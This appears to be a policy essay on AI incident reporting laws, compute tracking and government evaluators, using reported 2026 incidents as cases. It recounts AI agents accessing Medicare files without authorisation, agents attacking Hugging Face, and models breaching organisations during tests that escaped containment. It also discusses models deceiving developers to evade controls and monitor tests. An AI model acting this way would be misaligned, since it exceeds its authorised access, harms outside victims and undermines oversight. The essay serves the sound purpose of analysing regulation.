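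Confidential reporting is supposed to fill that gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only officials with a specific need to know may read it. This could give a government its first sign of a research-led transformation, but a company could accurately summarize catastrophic risk without mentioning how much of its research AI now does. With quarterly filing, a change the day after one summary could also go unreported for three months, which is half the warning time if outsiders have only six months.

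It is also unclear what the office could do with such news. SB 53 allows it to forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but the clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The law penalizes developers with fines and provides no power to halt a model. In a deployment-led transformation, most summaries would be dull, and a long run of these would be weak evidence that nothing dramatic was happening inside the laboratories.

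Developers must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights (the trained parameters) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a stolen model under SB 53 until someone was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without any injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

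The definition is no better suited to the deployment-led case. Most harm there would come from small incidents, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfairly refused loan, and SB 53 isn't designed to collect reports of those.

Whistleblower protection matters most in a research-led transformation, where employees would be the first to notice. It is also the only one of the four channels that works without management's cooperation. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter.

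But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who realises that the research agents can now work without her would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, and rapid progress isn't illegal. In the deployment-led case, the people who know most are nurses, claims handlers and caseworkers, who don't work for frontier developers.

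### New York, the European Union and Congress

Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that late amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred, so they can't wait until they are certain. New York's office may also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. However, the Act's injury conditions are the same as SB 53's, and it has no whistleblower section.

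The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories send their main report, which covers a model's risks and safeguards, to the Commission's AI Office before they place the model on the market. They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure after becoming aware of it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These deadlines are strict, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. The Code also calls for whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

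Two bills in the U.S. Congress would fill some gaps in the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury conditions, so developers would have to report any loss of control, or any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, within 72 hours. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the only one of the four American texts that lists automated AI research as reportable. It also covers near misses, where serious harm was likely and only luck prevented it.

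The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a developer to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer believes the implications could be serious. But researchers normally prompt their models. Read literally, the duty wouldn't cover a laboratory that told ten thousand agents to design its next model. The sponsor presumably doesn't want that, since his announcement in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a duty to report any evidence that a model can speed up AI development autonomously. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix the problem.

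| Text | Who it covers | Incident deadline | Internal use | Automated AI research | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days from discovery | Quarterly summary of risk assessments | Not named | In force |
| RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Quarterly summary of risk assessments | Not named | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
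| EU Code | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | 2 or 5 days for the types above; other limits for other harms | Main report falls due at market release | Incident categories depend on harm, not research ability | AI Office can enforce the underlying Act for new models |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Quarterly summary; outside assessors for the largest developers | Not named | In committee |
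| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Covered, with no need for a release | Named, but only "when unprompted" | In committee |

The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the effective date for New York. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that enforcement in Europe starts in August 2027 for models already on the market, a year later than for new ones.

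Neither federal bill is likely to move soon. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act was introduced in June and gained two Democratic cosponsors in August, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477* (2026). The House was due to break at the end of the week of 14 September and return after the November midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senators are negotiating a separate bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions. But it is unlikely to become law, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), because President Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

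Federal legislation may override state AI laws. The Senate draft would do so, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors name SB 53 and RAISE as targets in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill gives a new federal office 180 days to set up its reporting system. If the override took effect at once, developers might have no duty to report incidents during that time. The sponsors' summary mentions no whistleblower protection, and the AI Incident Reporting Act has none. California's whistleblower rules for employees might survive, since the summary doesn't list whistleblowing among the subjects to be overridden.

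### Would a deadline have helped in 2026?

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

If OpenAI found out on 1 August, it took 44 days to notice and the government learned 40 days later. If it found out on 31 August, it took 74 days to notice and the government learned 10 days later. Either way, more than half the delay came before discovery, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten it. With a 72-hour limit, the government would still have waited between 47 and 77 days. California's 15-day limit would have saved at most 25 days, and none if OpenAI found out on 26 August or later.

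Opening files without injuring anyone probably isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. The AI Incident Reporting Act fits better because it covers attempts to get unauthorized access to systems, but the report would go to the US Commerce Department. None of the American texts requires anyone to tell a foreign government, so Australia would still have depended on goodwill or on other law, such as data-breach rules.

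For companies to notice incidents sooner, the law has to require them to monitor their agents and keep logs before anything goes wrong, though logs help only if somebody checks them. The European Commission has taken this approach under the AI Act, and expects providers to continuously track and document signs of a coming incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that these signs are scattered, and that a provider can easily lose or overwrite them before it knows that anything has happened.

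Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was the first to disclose the July incident. It announced on 16 July that it had been attacked on 11–13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried out the attack. OpenAI had made this public by 23 July, when the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu responded to it in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

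A 72-hour deadline would have changed little here, because the week's delay came from working out who was responsible. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had the attackers' records, but nobody had both. An authority that received reports from victims could have asked every developer whether its agents had been active that week. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but this one would probably have fallen outside its definition. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would approach the problem from the victim's side. According to WLRN, it would call for guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on tracking agents and verifying who built them.

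OpenAI and METR did not publish detailed accounts until 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires supplemental reports as new facts emerge, so the US government, at least, could have had the details earlier.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the first breach happened in April, at least 91 days passed before the public heard of it. These dates don't show when Anthropic noticed the breaches, so it is hard to say how much a 72-hour rule would have helped. A regulator might have learned of them some weeks earlier from a quarterly internal-use summary, if Anthropic already knew.

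The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches both happened during evaluations, so a duty that starts at product release would not have covered them. They also show how an exemption for testing could be too broad. The AI Incident Reporting Act excludes misbehaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model isn't in production use and wouldn't behave similarly if it were. This is sensible because developers routinely provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but a lawyer could argue that the exemption still covers a hacking test that escaped its test environment. It would be safer to end the exemption as soon as a test reaches anyone else's system.

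SB 53 was in force during all of these incidents. Outsiders can't check whether the companies filed anything under it, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The first annual summary is due in January 2027 and will be anonymised. The incidents are also weak evidence about which transformation is coming. An agent's escape from a test is evidence of poor containment, and perhaps of strong hacking skills, but a laboratory could have this problem while people still did most of its research.

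### Counting harm when AI is everywhere

If millions of people use AI at work, there will be many incidents to report, but the number will be hard to interpret. Suppose doctors use an AI tool in 2 million consultations in one year and 8 million in the next. Harmful errors rise from 200 to 400, and hospitals report a fifth of them in both years. (These figures are invented.) The error rate has halved, from 100 per million consultations to 50, but the regulator receives 80 reports instead of 40, which makes the tool seem twice as dangerous.

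Now suppose a new law raises the reported share to 60% in the second year. Reports rise from 40 to 240, with no change in the tool. If hospitals instead lose interest and report only a tenth of cases, the count stays at 40 while the number of harmed patients doubles.

The number of reports is usage times the error rate times the share of errors that people report. A regulator who knows only the number of reports can't work out the error rate. She also needs usage figures, which deployers or developers can supply, and an estimate of the share reported, perhaps from checking a random sample of patient records. With those she can decide whether the tool is safe enough to keep. For other decisions, such as how many investigators to hire, the total number of harmed patients matters more than the rate.

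Databases built from news reports, such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, have no usage figures. The European Commission (2025) wants the AI Act's incident monitoring to match the OECD's framework where possible. Common categories are useful, but these databases still depend on what journalists cover, and journalists are more likely to write about a famous company or a dramatic accident than about an insurance model that overcharges thousands of people by $20 a month.

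Publication dates are also a misleading record of when incidents happened. A chart based on them would put the Medicare incident in September and all three of Anthropic's breaches at the end of July, suggesting a sudden wave in late summer even though some of the incidents happened months earlier. Reporters also look harder for similar stories after a big one. News databases are a decent source of ideas about what can go wrong, but a poor guide to whether things are getting worse.

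A proper reporting system would be better, and a bill in Congress proposes a modest one. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme at NIST, with common definitions and a national database of AI flaws and failures in all sectors. Because the programme is voluntary, the share of flaws and failures that get reported would still be unknown. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford University wants lawmakers to supplement pre-release tests with adverse-event reporting, so that governments can learn from how AI performs in practice.

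What reports reveal also depends on who has to file them. A duty on frontier developers leaves out most of what happens at the hospital, including how staff set up the tool, whether they overrode it, and what happened to the patient, and it doesn't cover smaller models at all. The sepsis tool in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so none of the state laws would have required a report.

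A reporting duty on deployers does not cover internal use or stolen weights, which are most of what matters in a research-led transformation. It can also leave patterns across deployers unnoticed. If the same fault harms one patient at each of 300 hospitals, each hospital sees one odd case, and only someone who collects all the reports can recognise the fault.

EU law includes both kinds of duty. The European Commission distinguishes serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, under Article 73 of the AI Act, from those involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, under Article 55. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so the reporting duty closer to everyday use will take effect late. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to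 regulate deployers and users, so states could still create reporting duties for everyday use themselves.

### What the duties cost

Publication can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. SB 53 and RAISE therefore let developers redact what they publish if they justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also have to send the government an unredacted copy. This seems better, because somebody independent could check whether a redaction was justified. But it would also put every frontier developer's secrets in one office, which would be a target for foreign spies.

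Officials may also receive more than they can read. Ten large developers filing every quarter would produce 40 summaries a year, which a small team could manage. Incident reports could be far more numerous, because any apparent attempt by a model to evade oversight may count under the AI Incident Reporting Act. If one company ran 50 million agent sessions a day, and one in a million contained such an attempt, it would have about 18,000 reportable events a year. Common events belong in a regular table, with a count and a usage figure, and only unusual ones need a written account.

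Deciding which events are unusual could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the problem to one under a 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed the law, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

Companies also have reasons to slant what they disclose. A developer that wants investors may exaggerate how much research its AI does, while one that expects a lawsuit may understate it. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can leave a flattering impression by choosing which true results to emphasise. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it is unlikely to deter much. Both federal bills would count each day of a continuing violation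 as a separate violation.

Heavier penalties, though, could make companies more careful about what they write down. The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this by restricting how governments use the reports. They could use a report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, but not to regulate the developer or prosecute it for the incident. They could still use evidence they obtained independently. This may be a reasonable trade-off in the research-led case, where a government most needs early warning and an emergency response. It would be a bad one in the deployment-led case, because the main reason to collect reports of many small harms is to write better rules.

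Standard figures are harder to slant than prose and quicker to read. An obvious one to add to the quarterly summaries is how much compute a developer uses to run AI for its own research. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on this. The figure would take little work to compile and would not reveal any algorithms. If it rose from 5% of the company's compute to 30% in two quarters, an official would have good reason to ask questions, though she would still have to trust the company's figure.

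## What can compute tracking see in each case?

If a developer tells the government that 30% of its compute goes to AI-run research, an official needs a way to check. Compute is easier to observe than an algorithm because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can restrict access to chips and count their use in operations (single arithmetic steps). This helps explain why so many proposals for AI rules start with compute.

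"Compute tracking" can refer to four kinds of record, though, and different people hold them.

| Record | Who holds the data | What exists in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold and where they are | Chipmakers, resellers and buyers | Company sales records; a US register and location checks are only proposals |
| Data centres and their power | Operators, cloud companies and utilities | Meters and billing records; a US duty to report large clusters ended in 2025 |
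| Compute used in a training run | The developer, and its cloud company if it rents chips | A duty to notify the European Commission above 10^25 operations; US state laws use 10^26 to define which developers they cover |
| How a developer divides compute between research, training and customers | The developer | Limited voluntary disclosure at most |

### Chips and data centres

Fist and colleagues want the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, to build a chip register from what chipmakers know about their customers. They also support the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to verify where AI chips are. A register would help enforce export limits and also give a government a rough upper bound on how much AI a company or country could run.

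A location check would reveal much less about who uses the chips. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, rented through a cloud service. A location check would have placed those chips in Thailand, but an official would have needed the cloud company's customer records to learn that a Chinese developer was renting them. "Know your customer" rules, which make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, could fill this gap, but Ansari points out that a customer can split its work among several companies or countries.

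Data centres become harder to hide as they grow. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an earlier language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Fist and colleagues cite a projection that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, at least 26,000 times as much. Infrared images can also reveal undeclared sites by their heat. But a power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often this method would raise false alarms.

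Software that classifies workloads can do better, because it also uses signs such as network traffic and memory use. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each group. It would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs, so almost three quarters of the alarms would be false. An inspector who can ask further questions could work with that list, but it would be a poor basis for fines. The 95% figure also applies only to customers who cooperate, since nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

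### How to count a training run

Laws on frontier models mostly depend on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

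Developers do the counting themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, include a simple formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *U* the utilisation, meaning the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

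Take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips that run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. For this chip, the guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%. The result is:

25,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This run would pass the EU threshold on its tenth day but end just short of the American threshold of 10^26. Four more days, or a utilisation of 53%, would take it past that. The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. If the states allowed the same tolerance, a developer could honestly report an estimate on either side of their threshold.

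Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify such figures. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills provide a decent check on *N* and *L*. If the developer owns its data centres, there may be no outside record.

The US government briefly collected information on frontier models directly. Fist and colleagues recount that it used emergency production powers to do so in January 2024, then proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea.

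Decisions about what to include in a compute total can matter more than arithmetic errors. Under the EU guidelines, developers must count fine-tuning and the compute they use to generate private training data. They can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and exploratory research. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model when they distil it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. A developer could therefore spend 10^26 operations on the parent without adding any of them to the smaller model's total.

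If another company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The company could train the model in the example for another 3 × 10^25 operations without becoming a provider, although that is three times the EU threshold for a new model.

### How a fixed threshold ages

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this cutoff became more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a state-of-the-art reasoning model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

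That figure understates the cost of repeating the whole project, because it leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, staff and the further training that turned the base model into R1. But a law based on training costs would presumably exclude much of that too. Even ten times DeepSeek's figure would be below $100 million, so SB 1047 probably wouldn't have covered R1.

A compute threshold would probably have missed the base model as well. Assuming a chip like the H100 rents for $2 an hour, $6 million buys 3 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, that is about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The European Commission could still have acted, because it can designate a model below the threshold that is as capable as the most advanced ones.

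"Obsolete" is still a little strong for SB 1047's cutoff, which would have continued to cover the most expensive training runs, at the companies where a research-led transformation would probably begin. It would have missed cheaper models with nearly the same capabilities, which matters more when the concern is misuse or wide deployment.

Algorithmic progress makes this problem worse. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast one. A law aimed at a particular dangerous capability therefore needs a compute threshold that falls over time.

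But the compute used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months, according to Ansari. A law aimed only at the most advanced models therefore needs a threshold that rises. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology changes, but a single threshold can't both rise and fall. Winter and Bullock would leave the definition to an agency that can update it, though the agency would still have to decide which models the law is meant to cover.

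### Research that stays below the threshold

Frontier developers will usually pass these thresholds anyway, so the law identifies roughly the right companies. In a research-led transformation, it is harder to notice how quickly those companies are progressing.

The 25,000 chips in the example could run 9,600 experiments of 10^22 operations each in the same 90 days. Each experiment would use a thousandth of the EU threshold, so none would require a notification. If the experiments led to a training method that was twice as efficient, the developer could match its previous model with 4.8 × 10^25 operations. A regulator who watched only training compute might conclude that the company was slowing down, even though its research had succeeded.

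The EU's exemption for exploratory research covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". If AI agents run the experiments and learn the lessons, the exemption may not apply, and the developer might have to count the compute from thousands of experiments towards its next model. The Commission probably didn't have this case in mind. Counting that compute would at least make some of the research visible, but the guidelines should address the case explicitly.

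How a developer divides its compute between research and customers would be more informative. A chip running a research agent can't serve a customer at the same time. If a company turns away paying customers to give its agents more chips, it probably expects their research to be worth more than the lost revenue. A shift toward research could also come from weak demand or a delayed product, but an official could ask the company about those.

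The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how they divide compute among several kinds of training, other research and commercial use. It also suggests comparing the compute used for experiments designed by AI with that used for experiments designed by people. This comparison would come closer to measuring automation, because a company can use much of its compute for research that people still direct.

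Splitting research compute further, into running the agents and running their experiments, could help with the dispute over compute bottlenecks. If agents come to need much less compute but experiments take a growing share of the total, experiments are probably the scarce input, which makes a software-only explosion less likely. If the agents' share grows instead, their labour may be replacing experiments. These trends are only suggestive, because better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need.

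Percentages can also mislead. If a company's total compute quadruples while the research share falls from 30% to 20%, its research compute still grows by a factor of 2.7. If software efficiency doubles three times, a constant 5% of the chips can run eight times as many agents. A low, steady share is therefore little reassurance. An official would also need to know the company's total compute and have a measure of the agents' work, such as how many tasks they completed without help.

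The Institute for Progress would rather have employees and industry bodies press for these disclosures than have the law require them, and it reserves legal duties for information about risk management. This seems too cautious. Companies are most likely to stop volunteering figures when the figures become commercially or politically sensitive, which is also when a government would most want them. Requiring the breakdown in developers' confidential quarterly summaries would be safer.

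### What serving capacity says about adoption

In a deployment-led transformation, compute should grow mainly in *inference*, the computing a model does when it answers a question or carries out a task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported estimate that inference uses about four times as much compute as training, and predicts that inference's share will grow. If that estimate is roughly right, rules that count only training compute leave out about four fifths of the total.

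More capacity for serving users is some evidence of adoption, or at least of adoption that companies expect. But the amount of compute per request can change quickly. If people make three times as many requests and a better model needs a quarter of the compute for each, serving compute falls by 25% although use has tripled. If the number of requests stays the same and models reason five times as long before they answer, compute rises fivefold with no new adoption. Requests and users are better measures, but a labour ministry still can't tell from them how much of the use is for work, such as handling insurance claims.

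Research agents also run on inference, so a data centre serving hospitals and one running AI researchers could look much the same from outside. Both draw a lot of power, and a classifier built to recognise training might flag neither. The best evidence of whether growth in inference comes from customers or from research is therefore the developer's own accounts, which show who asked for the work.

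Some inference also happens where no cloud company can record it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware. A clinic could download an open-weight model and run it on an ordinary office computer. This would produce no cloud bill, and the computer wouldn't appear in a register of advanced AI chips. If many organisations did this, measured serving capacity could level off while diffusion continued. A government would have to ask the organisations themselves about these uses.

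Inference makes training thresholds less reliable too. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or make many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. By the estimate above, DeepSeek's R1 would have met that condition. But so would a reasoning model trained on 260 H100s for 90 days, so the rule could cover many smaller developers. According to the same paper, many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference, which limits how far a small model can catch up.

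Counting inference directly would be harder still. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several organisations can share one piece of inference, and that it isn't always clear where a run begins and ends. One agent may save its intermediate results for another to use weeks later. If agents also learn as they work, inference becomes harder to distinguish from training.

### Can anyone verify the figures?

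Developers and cloud companies supply most of these numbers. Verification technology is meant to let an outsider check them without seeing trade secrets. The Institute for Progress describes four approaches:

- meters in data centres that infer the type of work from signals such as power use;
- secure mechanisms in chips that confirm facts about how someone is using them;
- spot checks, which rerun a small sample of the computing and compare the results with what the operator declared;
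- a trusted AI inspector that examines confidential records, answers a narrow question and then erases its memory.

An AI inspector could in principle report whether more than a fifth of a company's inference went to internal research, and reveal nothing else. But the Institute for Progress acknowledges that none of these technologies is mature. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium uniting government, industry and philanthropy, with CAISI as a co-leader. The consortium would fund prototypes, set up test hardware and coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars.

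One of its planned competitions would give each team a small cluster and have the teams make mock agreements about how to use the clusters. Teams could win prizes by breaking the agreements undetected or by proving that another team had broken them. This is a sensible way to test the technology, since a meter that works only when operators are honest is little better than trusting what they report.

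Progress has been uneven, according to Ansari's two papers. For inference, 15 of the 20 mechanisms in *Beyond Training* already have some basis in commercial products, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system itself. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record operations, but they were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so a determined operator could probably tamper with them. Secure on-chip meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become sufficiently common.

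Verification would probably matter less in a deployment-led transformation, but it would have some uses. For example, the Institute for Progress suggests that companies could prove to one another that they had not trained models on dangerous virology data. Fist and colleagues add that reliable location checks could make it safer to export more chips to friendly countries.

A research-led transformation gives stronger reasons to invest in compute tracking, especially if rival countries want to limit automated research and don't trust each other. Verification would cover only the data centres that each side had declared, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden ones. Within a single country, the Institute for Progress thinks legal penalties may be enough without new technology. Secure chip meters would become common only between about 2032 and 2034, even if work on them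 began today. Until then, a government that wants to check a developer's figures will have to rely mainly on billing records and inspectors.

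## What must public evaluators be able to test?

Billing records and inspectors can show how much computing a developer does, but not what the resulting models can do. To find that out, a government needs *evaluations*, which are structured tests of an AI model or of people using it. Some measure capability, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a program. Others measure tendencies, such as whether a model breaks into systems nobody asked it to touch. Still others measure the strength of the safeguards around a model.

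A score depends on the setup as well as the model. A model may fail a task in one attempt without tools, then pass with a browser and ten attempts. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent, especially if the evaluator had little time.

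### The public evaluators of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the science department, tests frontier models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its access depends on companies' goodwill. Funding is less of a constraint. The government announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

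Its US counterpart, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISSI has a role in the federal framework for testing frontier models before deployment, but the framework is voluntary. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A bill to write the centre into law passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

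The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. But the Act mainly covers models on the EU market and exempts research and development done before a model is placed on that market. A model that a developer uses only for its own research would probably fall outside these powers.

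The proposal to give the US centre $84 million a year comes from a costing that IFP (2026) published in May. It assumes about $350,000 per employee, including benefits and other employment costs, then adds 10% for overhead, and a further 10% for contracts and 8% for compute. With the proposed staff of 184, these assumptions reproduce the total:

184 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million

IFP also estimated that a minimal version would cost $26 million. This version could run basic tests for the most serious risks but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, so the administration in effect requested the minimal version.

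### Testing research ability before release

In a research-led transformation, developers could use the most important models internally for months before release. An evaluator who first sees a model two weeks before release may be testing one that has already designed its successor. The first test should therefore come before the developer gives the model broad access to research code and compute, and evaluators should test again when the model's tools or permissions change substantially.

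A useful test would resemble research. Evaluators could ask a model to find a cheaper way to train a small network to a fixed standard, and give experienced researchers the same problem, compute and deadline. The comparison would show which parts of the work the model could take over and how much that would cost. The problems would have to be unpublished, because a model may have seen published solutions in training.

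Public evaluators need more access than a customer gets. They need the developer's own research tools, because a model may do much better with those than with generic ones. They also need a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse requests. Records of how the developer's employees already use the model would help them judge whether the test resembles real research.

Public evaluators also need compute. Suppose a test has 20 problems, a model attempts each one 10 times, and the experiments in each attempt take 1,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, one round costs $400,000. IFP's $84 million budget includes about $5.7 million for compute, enough for 14 rounds a year if the centre ran no other tests. Testing four developers that each produce a new internal model every three months would take 16 rounds a year. A developer could supply the compute, but it might then see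 the problems and train its next model on them.

Evaluators should also test how well a developer supervises its research agents. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. An evaluator could secretly instruct some agents to copy a file to a forbidden location, then count how often the company's monitors notice. This would show whether the company was likely to catch agents that did this, but not whether agents would do it unprompted.

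### Testing AI at work

In a deployment-led transformation, the main questions are whether AI is reliable in ordinary use, how people misuse it, and what it does to users and the people their decisions affect. Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told the Associated Press that earlier tests of a flight-booking agent would check only the final booking. They could miss a huge mistake along the way, such as paying with somebody else's card. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

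Even a good test of the software doesn't show how people will use it at work. A *field trial* compares results with and without AI in a real workplace, preferably by assigning cases or whole teams at random. A hospital trial, for example, needs about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful errors from 2% to 1.5%. Twelve hospitals with 300 suitable patients a month each would need six months to enrol them, during which the supplier might update the model several times. The evaluator should decide beforehand which updates would require a new trial, and continue monitoring afterwards because staff may check the AI less carefully once they are used to it.

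These trials require access to patients, staff and records, but a hospital can run one without the model's source code. Some resources are useful for both kinds of test, as the table shows.

| Resource | Use in testing research ability | Use in testing AI at work | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test engineers | Setting research problems and running agents on them | Testing agents on ordinary tasks and reading their logs | Mostly |
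| Statisticians | Comparing models with researchers | Designing field trials and monitoring error rates | Yes |
| Secure facilities | Holding unreleased models and secret test problems | Holding patient and customer records | Partly, with separate access rules |
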